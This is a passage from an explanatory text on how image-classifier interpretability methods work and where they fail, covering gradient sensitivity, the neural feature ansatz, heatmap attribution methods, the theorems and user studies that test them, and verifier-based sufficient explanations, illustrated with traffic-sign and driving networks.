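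A car would benefit from this only if the planner responded sensibly to an uncertain answer, such as by slowing down. The evidence is qualitative and comes from maps of two-dimensional examples. Kuehn and Wöhrer leave images to future work. The computation needed for the penalty grows with the square of the time it covers, which is another reason to restrict it to the early flow. A low exponent also does not prove robustness, because the Jacobian describes only very small changes around one input.

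Panahi and colleagues tried a different penalty on the same toy problem. It discourages hidden-layer stretching away from the boundary and any stretching that doesn't affect the output. After further training without the penalty, 924 of 4,813 test points had more hidden-layer stretching than the nearest point on the boundary, compared with 6 after training with it. Accuracy was nearly the same (96.94 percent without the penalty and 96.96 percent with it), but the median estimated distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18.

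Both experiments complicate explanation because they show that two networks can give nearly the same answers and have very different maps of sensitivity. A map of exponents describes how a particular network reaches its answers, and an engineer cannot infer it from ordinary tests of whether the network's labels are correct.

### How training makes a network sensitive

None of this accounts for why a trained network is sensitive to some pixels and not others. For that, researchers have to follow the weights during training. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a simple relation between a layer's weights and the network's sensitivity to that layer's input. For the first layer, it is

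WᵀW ∝ average of g(x) · g(x)ᵀ over the training images x

The left side is a table with one row and one column per pixel, built from the first layer's weights W. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one pixel, so it measures how strongly the layer amplifies that pixel. On the right, g(x) is the gradient, which lists how much the output changes when each pixel of x changes slightly. Multiplying every entry of g(x) by every entry, including itself, gives a second table of the same size, called the gradient outer product.

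In the two-pixel network, an image in the bottom triangle has the gradient (2, −2) and one in the right triangle has (1, −3). The squared components are 4 and 4 for the first image, and 1 and 9 for the second. Their averages are 2.5 for the first pixel and 6.5 for the second, so over these two images the output is more sensitive to the second pixel. The off-diagonal entry is the average of the products of each gradient's two components, −4 and −3, which is −3.5. It is negative because brightening the first pixel raises the output, while brightening the second lowers it.

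Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the relation an ansatz, meaning an assumed form that still needs justification. If the relation holds, training amplifies the parts of the input that most affect the output. They tested it on 121 classification tasks with tables of data, using networks with five hidden layers, and the median correlation between the two sides of the relation was above 0.85. For networks that classified photographs of faces, the correlation in the first layer was above 0.97 in each of four tasks.

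One of their networks decided whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick, with 90.79 percent accuracy. Viewed as a picture, the diagonal of the table highlighted the eyes rather than the mouth. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. When they replaced the highlighted eye regions, it fell by 27.22 points. The table had led them to predict that the network relied on an unintended cue, and changing the images confirmed this. An engineer who suspects that a sign network relies on junctions needs this kind of result.

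### The convolutional version

Convolutional filters act on patches, so the relation needs a different form. In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) take the gradient with respect to each patch and sum the outer products over all positions and images. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers, so the table for a first layer that uses such patches has 27 rows and 27 columns, whatever the image size.

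They checked the relation on AlexNet and on families of larger convolutional and residual networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and of VGG13, a 13-layer network. It was higher after training than before, which suggests that training produces the relation. They also found consistently high correlations in a smaller convolutional network trained on several other collections, including one of German traffic signs.

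In their most interesting experiment, Beaglehole and colleagues replaced the neural network with a kernel machine, an older kind of classifier that compares a new image with the training images using a fixed measure of similarity. They trained it on photographs of house numbers, computed its table of gradients, used the table to reweight the pixels in each patch, and trained it again. After several rounds, the strongest patterns in the table resembled edge detectors. They also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs, which were not in the machine's training data.

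So edge detectors can arise without backpropagation or layers of neurons if edges affect the answer most. This may explain why PilotNet's early layers outlined the road although nobody had labelled its edges. On traffic signs, the reweighting raised the kernel machine's accuracy from 91.76 to 93.02 percent, close to the 93.35 percent of a small convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of object, the reweighting did not change accuracy.

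### Is it a law?

A high correlation between weights and gradients does not show that one produces the other, and the proofs cover only special cases. Beaglehole and colleagues prove the convolutional relation only for one training step, starting with all the layer's weights at zero.

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves a version for networks without ReLU or any other nonlinear function. If training starts from suitably balanced weights and proceeds in infinitely small steps, then in a network with L layers, WᵀW equals the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. For example, if a network has three layers, each with a single weight of 2, it multiplies the input by 8, so the squared gradient is 64. The cube root of 64 is 4, the square of the first layer's weight.

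With ReLU the relation can fail. Tansley and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs spread evenly over positive and negative values. A network with two hidden units can compute this function if each unit reads one input. WᵀW then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each unit is on for half the inputs and both are on for a quarter, so the average gradient outer product has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. No power of that matrix has zeros off the diagonal. Tansley and colleagues add that a wider network could compute the same function and satisfy the relation, so the function alone does not determine whether the relation holds.

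Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, call the ansatz an educated guess and derive a replacement. They assume that training includes weight decay, a penalty of strength c that pulls weights towards zero. When training has converged, this pull exactly balances the pull of the data. Multiplying that balance by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/(n·c)) · Σ qᵢ · hᵢᵀ

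where n is the number of training examples, hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and qᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. This is a theorem rather than a guess, but it applies only at convergence. On fully connected networks trained on digits and small photographs, it generally matched the weights better than the ansatz did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed training problems in which the ansatz's predictions are almost uncorrelated with the true weights. Their algebra suggests why it usually works, since the two formulas often have similar terms. The ansatz is therefore best treated as a good approximation for many trained networks, and an engineer should check it on the network in question before relying on it.

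### What the sensitive direction means

Applied to the sign network, these methods faithfully describe its computation. For one photograph, the Jacobian of the gap between the Stop and 60 logits gives the pattern of pixel changes that alters the gap fastest, and a rough distance to the decision boundary. Comparing the Jacobians of successive layers shows where in the network the stretching happens.

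Like the weights in the local formula, however, the pattern refers to single pixels rather than objects. It also might not resemble any change that could happen on a road. The network may handle dirt, rain and fading well even if a carefully chosen change of the same size would alter the label.

Averaging over many images can make the result easier to read. It did for lipstick because eyes appear in roughly the same place in every photograph of a face, but signs and kerbs can appear almost anywhere in a full camera frame. The convolutional table discards position, and the same edge filter responds to the side of an octagonal sign and to a kerb. An engineer could learn from the table that the network amplifies edges, but not which edges determine whether it classifies a sign as Stop or 60.

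Even a clear answer about what the network depends on would not settle whether it should depend on it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes from trucks after adding a small star to the corner of each image, white for one class and black for the other. At first the network fitted its training images almost perfectly but scored only about 80 percent on test images. With further training it came to depend on the star, and its test accuracy rose to 99.38 percent. The gradients correctly located the star, but they did not show that the network was wrong to rely on it. The researchers knew that only because they had added the star themselves.

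## Do heatmaps show why the network decided as it did?

An attribution method scores each pixel for its contribution to one output of the network. Engineers usually draw these scores as colours over the image, producing a heatmap. The common methods measure different things, so a heatmap that is bright on a Stop sign's octagon and dark on the junction behind it may or may not mean that the network used the octagon.

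### Four ways to score a pixel

The simplest score for a pixel is the gradient of the logit with respect to that pixel's brightness. Within a linear region, this gradient is the pixel's weight in the local formula. Some engineers multiply the gradient by the brightness, so a black pixel always scores zero.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Each filter k in that layer produces a coarse grid of responses A(x, y, k). Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit z over each grid to get one weight per filter, and then adds up the weighted grids:

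a(k) = average over x, y of ∂z/∂A(x, y, k)

map(x, y) = ReLU(Σ a(k) · A(x, y, k))

Software then stretches this map over the picture. In a typical network that reads images 224 pixels wide, the last grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A map this coarse can highlight a sign but not the individual letters on it.

Integrated Gradients compares the image x with a baseline b, often a black image. It follows a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

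IG(j) = (x(j) − b(j)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(j) at b + α(x − b) dα

SHAP also needs a baseline, usually a sample of training examples, but it switches pixels one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones. A pixel's score is the change in the output when it is switched, averaged over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. An image has too many pixels to try every order, so the software approximates the average, for instance by switching groups of pixels together.

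The earlier two-pixel network gives the image (0.8, 0.4) a score of 0.6. With a single image as the baseline for SHAP too, the methods divide this score as follows.

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Gradient times brightness | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1.47 | −0.87 | 0.6 |
| SHAP, black baseline | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
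| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| SHAP, white baseline | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

All of these numbers are correct for their baselines. The second pixel counts against Stop with a black baseline, because it is brighter than black, and in favour of Stop with a white baseline, because it is darker than white. If an engineer shows only one of the two heatmaps, the viewer cannot see that the engineer chose a baseline.

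The viewer also needs to know which question the heatmap addresses. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) gives the example of a map that highlights fur. Fur texture may help to distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu, but it doesn't help to distinguish a dog from a cat. To explain why the network chose "Stop" and not "60", the engineer should attribute the difference between the two logits instead of the Stop logit alone.

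### What the scores must add up to

The last four rows of the table have sums that equal the network's score for the image minus its score for the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness:

sum of all attributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A second property, linearity, applies to networks whose output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. It requires each feature's attribution to be the same as if that feature's function were the whole network. Both properties sound fair, and many people prefer Integrated Gradients and SHAP to the plain gradient because these methods satisfy both.

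A function of one feature shows what completeness can hide:

f(t) = ReLU(t) − 2·ReLU(t − 0.5)

As t goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, the output f(t) rises to 0.5 and falls back to 0. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second, so Integrated Gradients assigns the feature a score of 0. Raising t from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output by 0.1, so the score of 0 doesn't mean that the feature has no effect here. SHAP also assigns 0, as any complete method must, because f(1) − f(0) = 0. The plain gradient at t = 1 is −1, which correctly describes the effect of a small change in t.

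The function −f, whose output rises by 0.1, and a function that is 0 everywhere also get a score of 0. The score can therefore be 0 whether a feature lowers the output, raises it or has no effect. Conversely, subtracting 2·ReLU(0.5 − t) from f changes f only below t = 0.5 but raises the score from 0 to 1. The feature now appears to support the output, even though increasing it from 1 lowers the output exactly as before.

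### The first impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of example into a general theorem. They treat reading a heatmap as a statistical test. A user has two hypotheses about how the network behaves near an image, such as "brightening this pixel raises the Stop score" and "brightening it lowers the score". The user may choose between them by any rule that uses only the attributions for that image.

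A rule has two success rates, one for networks that fit the first hypothesis (its specificity) and one for networks that fit the second (its sensitivity). Each rate is for the network on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that for every complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and so does equally well. In the worst case, then, the attributions are no better than guessing.

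The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range the user cares about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size. The proof constructs two networks that behave differently near the image but have the same attribution, much like f and −f.

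A trained network may not resemble these constructions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tables of data and three image collections. For 20 examples per network, they used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, then checked the predictions by varying the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

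The image results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they sound. Each feature was a single pixel, which the researchers varied by up to a tenth of its range, and a crash investigator would not ask about the effect of such a small change. The experiments are good evidence against reading one pixel's score as a prediction, but they don't show that a heatmap is equally poor at locating a whole octagon.

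### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the network on altered inputs. To test whether a watermark affects an X-ray classifier, the user changes the watermark at random many times and checks whether the output ever changes by more than a set amount. If it does, the watermark has an effect, so the test gives no false alarms, but it can miss an effect. If a tenth of the possible changes would reveal the effect, 22 random changes will all miss it about one time in ten.

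The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features. By one calculation, about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence on a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 percent of the time, provided the network's output cannot change too steeply. An engineer testing a network that reads road signs would do better to vary a few features that matter on the road, such as the octagon, the lettering and the junction. A random sample still can't rule out an effect for every possible change, which takes a formal proof.

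The theorem also does not rule out attribution methods in narrower settings. If the network is linear, most methods describe it correctly. If the question concerns only a tiny change, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gives the right answer. Complete and linear methods can still fail when the only added assumption is a limit on how steep the network can be, but the theorem may not apply if a developer can establish something stronger about the networks that training actually produces. The theorem also concerns a user who sees the attributions for one image, whereas an engineer can compare heatmaps for hundreds of images and notice that they repeatedly highlight the road markings.

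Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to drop one of its premises. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that the completeness axiom is too restrictive and keeps only linearity. It starts with functions that are 1 inside a region and 0 outside, for which the right attribution is easier to agree on, and builds a full model's attributions from these. An engineer would still have to check whether the resulting scores predict what the network does.

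### When two features always appear together

A second impossibility result concerns networks that a company retrains. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, as opposed to heatmaps of single images. They define three desirable properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more.
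- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model from a different random start.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if different training runs produce models that rely on two features in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to put one of the two first, say the octagon above the junction. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But some models rely more on the junction, so the ranking is not faithful to them. They also verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

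The condition about opposite orders typically holds when features are strongly correlated. Caraker and colleagues prove that it must hold if the features are interchangeable in the data, training is random, and neither the algorithm nor the model's design favours one of them. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 percent. The problem disappears if the features are uncorrelated, if training always yields the same model, or if the design favours one feature. Users who accept ties can also get a stable ranking by averaging the importance scores of 25 or more separately trained models, which puts interchangeable features in the same place.

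If an octagon and a junction always appear together in the training images, one training run might produce a network that relies mostly on the octagon and another a network that relies mostly on the junction, even though one may be easier to learn. This matters little to a crash investigator, who needs a ranking only for the network in the damaged car. But a regulator cannot assume that a ranking for the version submitted for approval still holds after the next update.

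### Does the heatmap depend on the network at all?

A heatmap method can fail in a more basic way than either theorem describes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. A heatmap that looks the same after either change cannot explain what the original network learned.

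The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced heatmaps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result, because randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of its scores almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible long afterwards. People who judge a heatmap by whether it shows the bird can therefore be impressed by one from a network that cannot recognize birds.

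Later researchers found that the randomization tests were unreliable for comparing methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that some results also depend on how the tester randomizes the weights.

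In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) identified two reasons for such results. First, a heatmap of pure noise changes completely every time, so it gets an excellent score despite being useless. Second, randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after the randomization. In a different test, which blurs the highest-scoring parts of the image and measures the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

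Researchers still use the test, but with less confidence in what it proves. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several and reports that the SplitLRP method barely reacts to it. After the last three layers of VGG16 were randomized, the method's ranking of pixels still had a correlation of about 1.00 with the original. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task. Binder and colleagues' argument casts doubt on whether passing is even necessary, at least when only the top layers are randomized.

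### Do heatmaps help people predict a network?

Several experiments have tested whether people can use heatmaps. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a convolutional network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants saw 12 similar images with the network's answers, and half the participants also saw heatmaps of those images. Participants who saw heatmaps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those who didn't. The difference amounts to less than one extra correct answer per person and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

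*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger experiment with 1,150 participants and three tasks. It analyses the answers of about 240 people for each task. In one task, a network told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. In another, it sorted leaves that most people cannot tell apart. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. Participants studied examples with heatmaps, then predicted the network's answers for new images shown without heatmaps. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three rounds.

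| Heatmap during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. Over all three rounds, it was the only method that helped significantly with both the huskies and the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

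Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the network relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. If both species' heatmaps highlight the ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. Signs for 60 and 80 km/h would pose the same problem, since a heatmap could highlight the first digit on both. Spotting a network that relies on junctions is more like the husky task, in which Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points.

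They also compared usefulness with a standard automatic measure of faithfulness, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the network's score drops. The measure did not predict which heatmaps helped people. This could mean that faithfulness matters little to users or that this is a poor way to measure it.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, separated these possibilities by controlling faithfulness. They showed 200 people artificial graphs, each with a highlighted stretch that supposedly explained a simulated classifier's decision. Because they had designed the classifier's rule, they could make the highlight overlap the true region by exactly 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. The participants practised for 20 rounds with feedback, then predicted 20 more decisions from the highlights. Guessing would be right about 50 percent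 of the time.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 69.0 percent | 14 of 51 |
| 85 percent | 62.5 percent | 17 of 51 |
| 70 percent | 54.4 percent | 4 of 50 |
| 55 percent | 52.5 percent | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness mattered, and at 70 percent overlap the benefit had almost gone. But even with perfectly faithful highlights, many people's predictions were close to chance. Of the 23 people who correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions with those highlights, only 12 could describe the rule. Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55 percent overlap, 37 percent still agreed that they understood how the system worked. Abstract graphs are harder to interpret than photographs, so the exact percentages may not apply to road scenes.

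The wider literature is just as mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images. Of the 47 that included a comparison without heatmaps, 55 percent found some benefit, 30 percent found some harm and 70 percent found no effect in at least one condition; many reported more than one kind of result. Heatmaps helped most consistently in detecting biases and bugs. When people had to classify the images themselves with a network's help, heatmaps tended to help only if the network was right, and several studies found that they made people more likely to accept its mistakes. An engineer looking for junctions therefore has more reason to use heatmaps than a safety driver who must decide whether to take over.

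### Heatmaps on driving networks

NVIDIA's PilotNet team produced some of the first heatmaps of a steering network. In a 2017 follow-up paper, they averaged the responses in each convolutional layer. Starting from the last layer, they enlarged the average to the size of the one before it, multiplied the two, and repeated this back to the image. The heatmaps highlighted lane markings, the edges of the road and other cars. To test whether these areas controlled the steering, the team moved parts of the image sideways. Moving only the highlighted areas changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, while moving everything else had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted areas mattered, but it doesn't show which features within them the network used.

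Later studies have often relied on weaker tests. *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) applied the randomization test to a detector that combines several cameras. When all the weights were random, the heatmaps became meaningless, so the method passed. When only the transformer was random and the convolutional backbone kept its trained weights, the heatmaps were noisy but still highlighted some relevant objects. Such a heatmap may therefore look sensible partly because the backbone responds to objects in general, regardless of how the detector uses them.

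Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the network itself easier to interpret. Their system drives in the CARLA simulator using one front camera and a ResNet-34. They added a training penalty that pushes the network's feature maps to respond to different parts of the image, which makes each map sparser and more localized. They measured how well the highlighted areas overlapped with regions marked in advance as relevant, and how closely total highlighting followed the steering, throttle and brake. The system committed fewer traffic violations than the version without the penalty.

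None of these three results shows that the heatmaps are faithful. Overlap with marked regions shows that the network highlights what people expect, but a network could do this even if its final layers did not use those regions. Highlighting and braking might rise together only because both increase in busy scenes. The penalty could have improved the driving by giving the network more varied features, whether or not the heatmaps describe how it uses them.

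The network computes attention maps itself and multiplies its features by them. This makes the maps seem more trustworthy, but a large attention weight does not guarantee a large effect, since later layers can ignore or cancel the feature it amplifies. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with written reasons. Its network takes a dashboard camera image, chooses among four actions, such as stopping or turning left, and selects from 21 possible reasons, such as a red light or a pedestrian. The part that selects the reasons receives the action probabilities, so that it can explain the decision the network actually made.

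The system's score depends on whether both the action and the reason match the dataset's labels, and only 33 sensible pairings of the two are accepted. This is stricter than scoring actions alone, but it still compares the reasons with what people wrote about the scene, not with what caused the network's decision. Feeding the decision into the part that produces the reasons may even make this problem worse, because that part can learn which reasons usually accompany "stop" without picking up what caused the network to stop this time. If the stated reason is a pedestrian, a more direct test would be to remove the pedestrian from the image and check whether the network still chooses to stop.

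## Can an explanation come with a proof?

Removing a pedestrian from an image tests one alternative to what the camera recorded. A verifier can check infinitely many at once, such as every version of a photograph in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than a tenth of its range. It either proves that the network gives the same answer for all of them, finds one that gets a different answer (a counterexample), or stops without a result. Several research groups now use verifiers to build explanations that, unlike heatmaps, come with a proof. Most of these explanations concern pixels, but researchers have also begun to prove statements about circuits, which are small groups of units inside a network.

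### How a verifier works

Most verifiers check local robustness. An engineer chooses an image and a limit ε, and the verifier tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. For all images within this limit, it calculates a lower bound on the gap between the logit of the original answer and the highest other logit. If the bound is positive, the network gives the same answer for all of them.

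*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the gap for the whole set of images. If the bound is too low, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular ReLU unit on and one with it off, and bounds the gap in each. It repeats this until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

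The earlier two-pixel network computes the score s = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and outputs Stop if s exceeds 0.1. The image (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.8. If each pixel may change by up to 0.15, x1 lies between 0.55 and 0.85 and x2 between 0.15 and 0.45. The first unit's input is then between 0.1 and 0.7, so that unit is always on. The second unit's input is between −0.3 and 0.3, so it may be on or off.

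The crudest bound combines the worst value of each unit, which gives 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1. This is too low for a proof, but it is also too pessimistic, because no single image produces both worst values. A better bound uses the fact that, for inputs u between −0.3 and 0.3, ReLU(u) never rises above the straight line 0.5·(u + 0.3). Putting this line in place of the second unit gives

s ≥ 2·(x1 − x2) − 0.5·(x1 + x2 − 0.7) = 1.5·x1 − 2.5·x2 + 0.35

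The right side is lowest at (0.55, 0.45), where it equals 0.05. That is still below 0.1, so the verifier splits on the second unit.

| Second unit | Formula for s | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 2·x1 − 2·x2 | 0.2 |
| On | x1 − 3·x2 + 1 | 0.2 |

Both values exceed 0.1, which proves that the answer is Stop for every image in the set. If each pixel could change by 0.2 instead, the set would include (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0 and is therefore a counterexample.

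In a large network, the bound may still be too low after one split, so the verifier has to split again. With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Twenty units give about a million, and 230,000 units give a number with about 69,000 digits. Usually the verifier can prove many cases without splitting them further, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with n.

A better procedure is unlikely to remove the problem entirely, because neural network verification is NP-hard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that turns logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables into ReLU networks, each built so that a certain output is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier guaranteed to be fast on every ReLU network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody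 has a method that does. Engineers therefore set a time limit and accept that some questions will go unanswered.

### Sufficient explanations

A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that, held fixed, keeps the answer the same however the others vary within stated limits. If E is the set, x the original image and x′ any altered image, the condition is

if x′(j) = x(j) for every pixel j in E, and |x′(j) − x(j)| ≤ ε for every other pixel, then x′ gets the same answer as x

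The set of all pixels always satisfies this, so the aim is to find a smaller one. The simplest method is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every pixel fixed and goes through them in some order. For each pixel, it uses the verifier to check whether the answer stays the same when this pixel varies along with all those already freed. If the verifier proves that it does, the pixel stays free. If not, the algorithm fixes it again. The pixels still fixed at the end form the explanation.

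Suppose a network has three pixels, computes

s = x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5

and answers Stop if s is above 0 and 60 otherwise. The image is (1, 1, 1), which scores 1.5, and a freed pixel may fall as low as 0. Freeing x1 is safe, because the score cannot drop below 0.5. Freeing x2 as well is not, because (0, 0, 1) scores −0.5. The algorithm fixes x2 again and tries x3, but (0, 1, 0) also scores −0.5. The explanation is therefore {x2, x3}. If the algorithm tests the pixels in the opposite order, it frees x3 and returns {x1, x2}.

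The verifier has proved both explanations correct. But an engineer who saw only {x2, x3} might conclude that the network ignores x1, which has the same weight as the other two pixels. A sufficient explanation shows that certain pixels are enough for the answer, but the network may use the others too.

The order can also affect the size of the explanation. If the score is 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 1.5, testing x1 first gives {x2, x3}, while testing it last gives {x1}. Neither set contains an unnecessary pixel, but one is twice as large. De Palma and colleagues compared several orders on a small traffic-sign network, and the average explanation size ranged from 287 to 852 pixels depending on the order.

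The limit ε matters even more. If each pixel in the first three-pixel example may fall only to 0.6, the score cannot drop below 3 × 0.6 − 1.5 = 0.3. The algorithm then frees all three pixels and returns an empty explanation, even though the score depends only on those pixels. Similarly, if the pixels of a sign may change by only a tenth of their range, a red octagon stays clearly visible in every permitted image, so an explanation that leaves out the octagon does not show that the network ignored it.

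To find out whether the network relies on the junction, an engineer could instead have the verifier let the sign's pixels take any value while holding the rest of the image fixed. A proof that the network always answers Stop would establish that the surroundings alone were enough for that answer. But a verifier is most likely to run out of time on questions like this, because such wide ranges leave many more ReLU units undecided.

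### Making the computation faster

VeriX, which Min Wu, Haoze Wu and Clark Barrett introduced in 2023, applies the deletion algorithm to image networks, calling the verifier once for each pixel. Its successor VeriX+ makes fewer calls by trying to free a group of pixels together and halving the group if the verifier finds no proof. According to De Palma and colleagues, researchers can compute explanations that provably contain no unnecessary pixels only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU units. For larger networks, the explanations are still sufficient but may include pixels that the algorithm could have freed with a stronger verifier.

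In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce the computation needed by merging units to build a smaller network. They design it so that any explanation sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the explanation is too large, they restore some of the detail and try again. This approach is called abstraction and refinement.

De Palma and colleagues' own program, FaVeX, keeps the full network and avoids repeating work. Consecutive questions to the verifier usually differ by a single pixel, so FaVeX reuses the cases into which it split the previous question. It starts each search for a counterexample from the image that came closest to changing the answer last time, and alters only the newly freed pixel. Like VeriX+, it begins by testing groups of pixels, but it switches to single pixels once the groups stop yielding proofs. On a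 traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 units, FaVeX took 30 seconds on average, compared with 688 seconds for pixel-by-pixel testing, and produced explanations of the same size.

They also tried a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units, which its developers had trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 60 seconds per question, the standard method took about four hours to explain each handwritten digit. The average explanation contained 452 of the digit's 784 pixels, too much of the image to be informative. The verifier found no counterexamples, so they could not tell which of the 452 pixels were necessary.

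The cause is how the standard algorithm responds when the verifier runs out of time. Suppose 300 pixels can safely vary, but the verifier can prove this for only 250. The algorithm frees a 251st pixel, the verifier runs out of time, and the algorithm fixes that pixel again and tries another in its place. It never has more than 251 free pixels, so it never reaches the point where a counterexample exists.

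De Palma and colleagues leave such unresolved pixels free in later questions, so the set of varying pixels keeps growing until real counterexamples appear. The resulting explanation has two groups of pixels. The first group has counterexamples, so the answer can change if these pixels vary together with the free and unresolved ones. The second group contains the unresolved pixels, for which the verifier reached no conclusion. Holding both groups fixed is still provably enough to keep the answer the same.

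| Images | Definition | Pixels with a counterexample | Unresolved pixels | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Standard | 0 | 452 | 4.0 hours |
| Handwritten digits | Two-level | 207 | 249 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs | Standard | 0 | 731 | 7.1 hours |
| Small photographs | Two-level | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

These are averages over only three images of each kind. In one digit, the pixels with counterexamples covered a small area and pointed to a recognisable way of turning it into another digit. That is encouraging, but De Palma and colleagues didn't test whether people could use such pictures to predict what the network would do. The division into two levels also depends on the order of testing. With VeriX's order, the photographs had 729 pixels with a counterexample rather than 467.

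### Stop against 60 km/h

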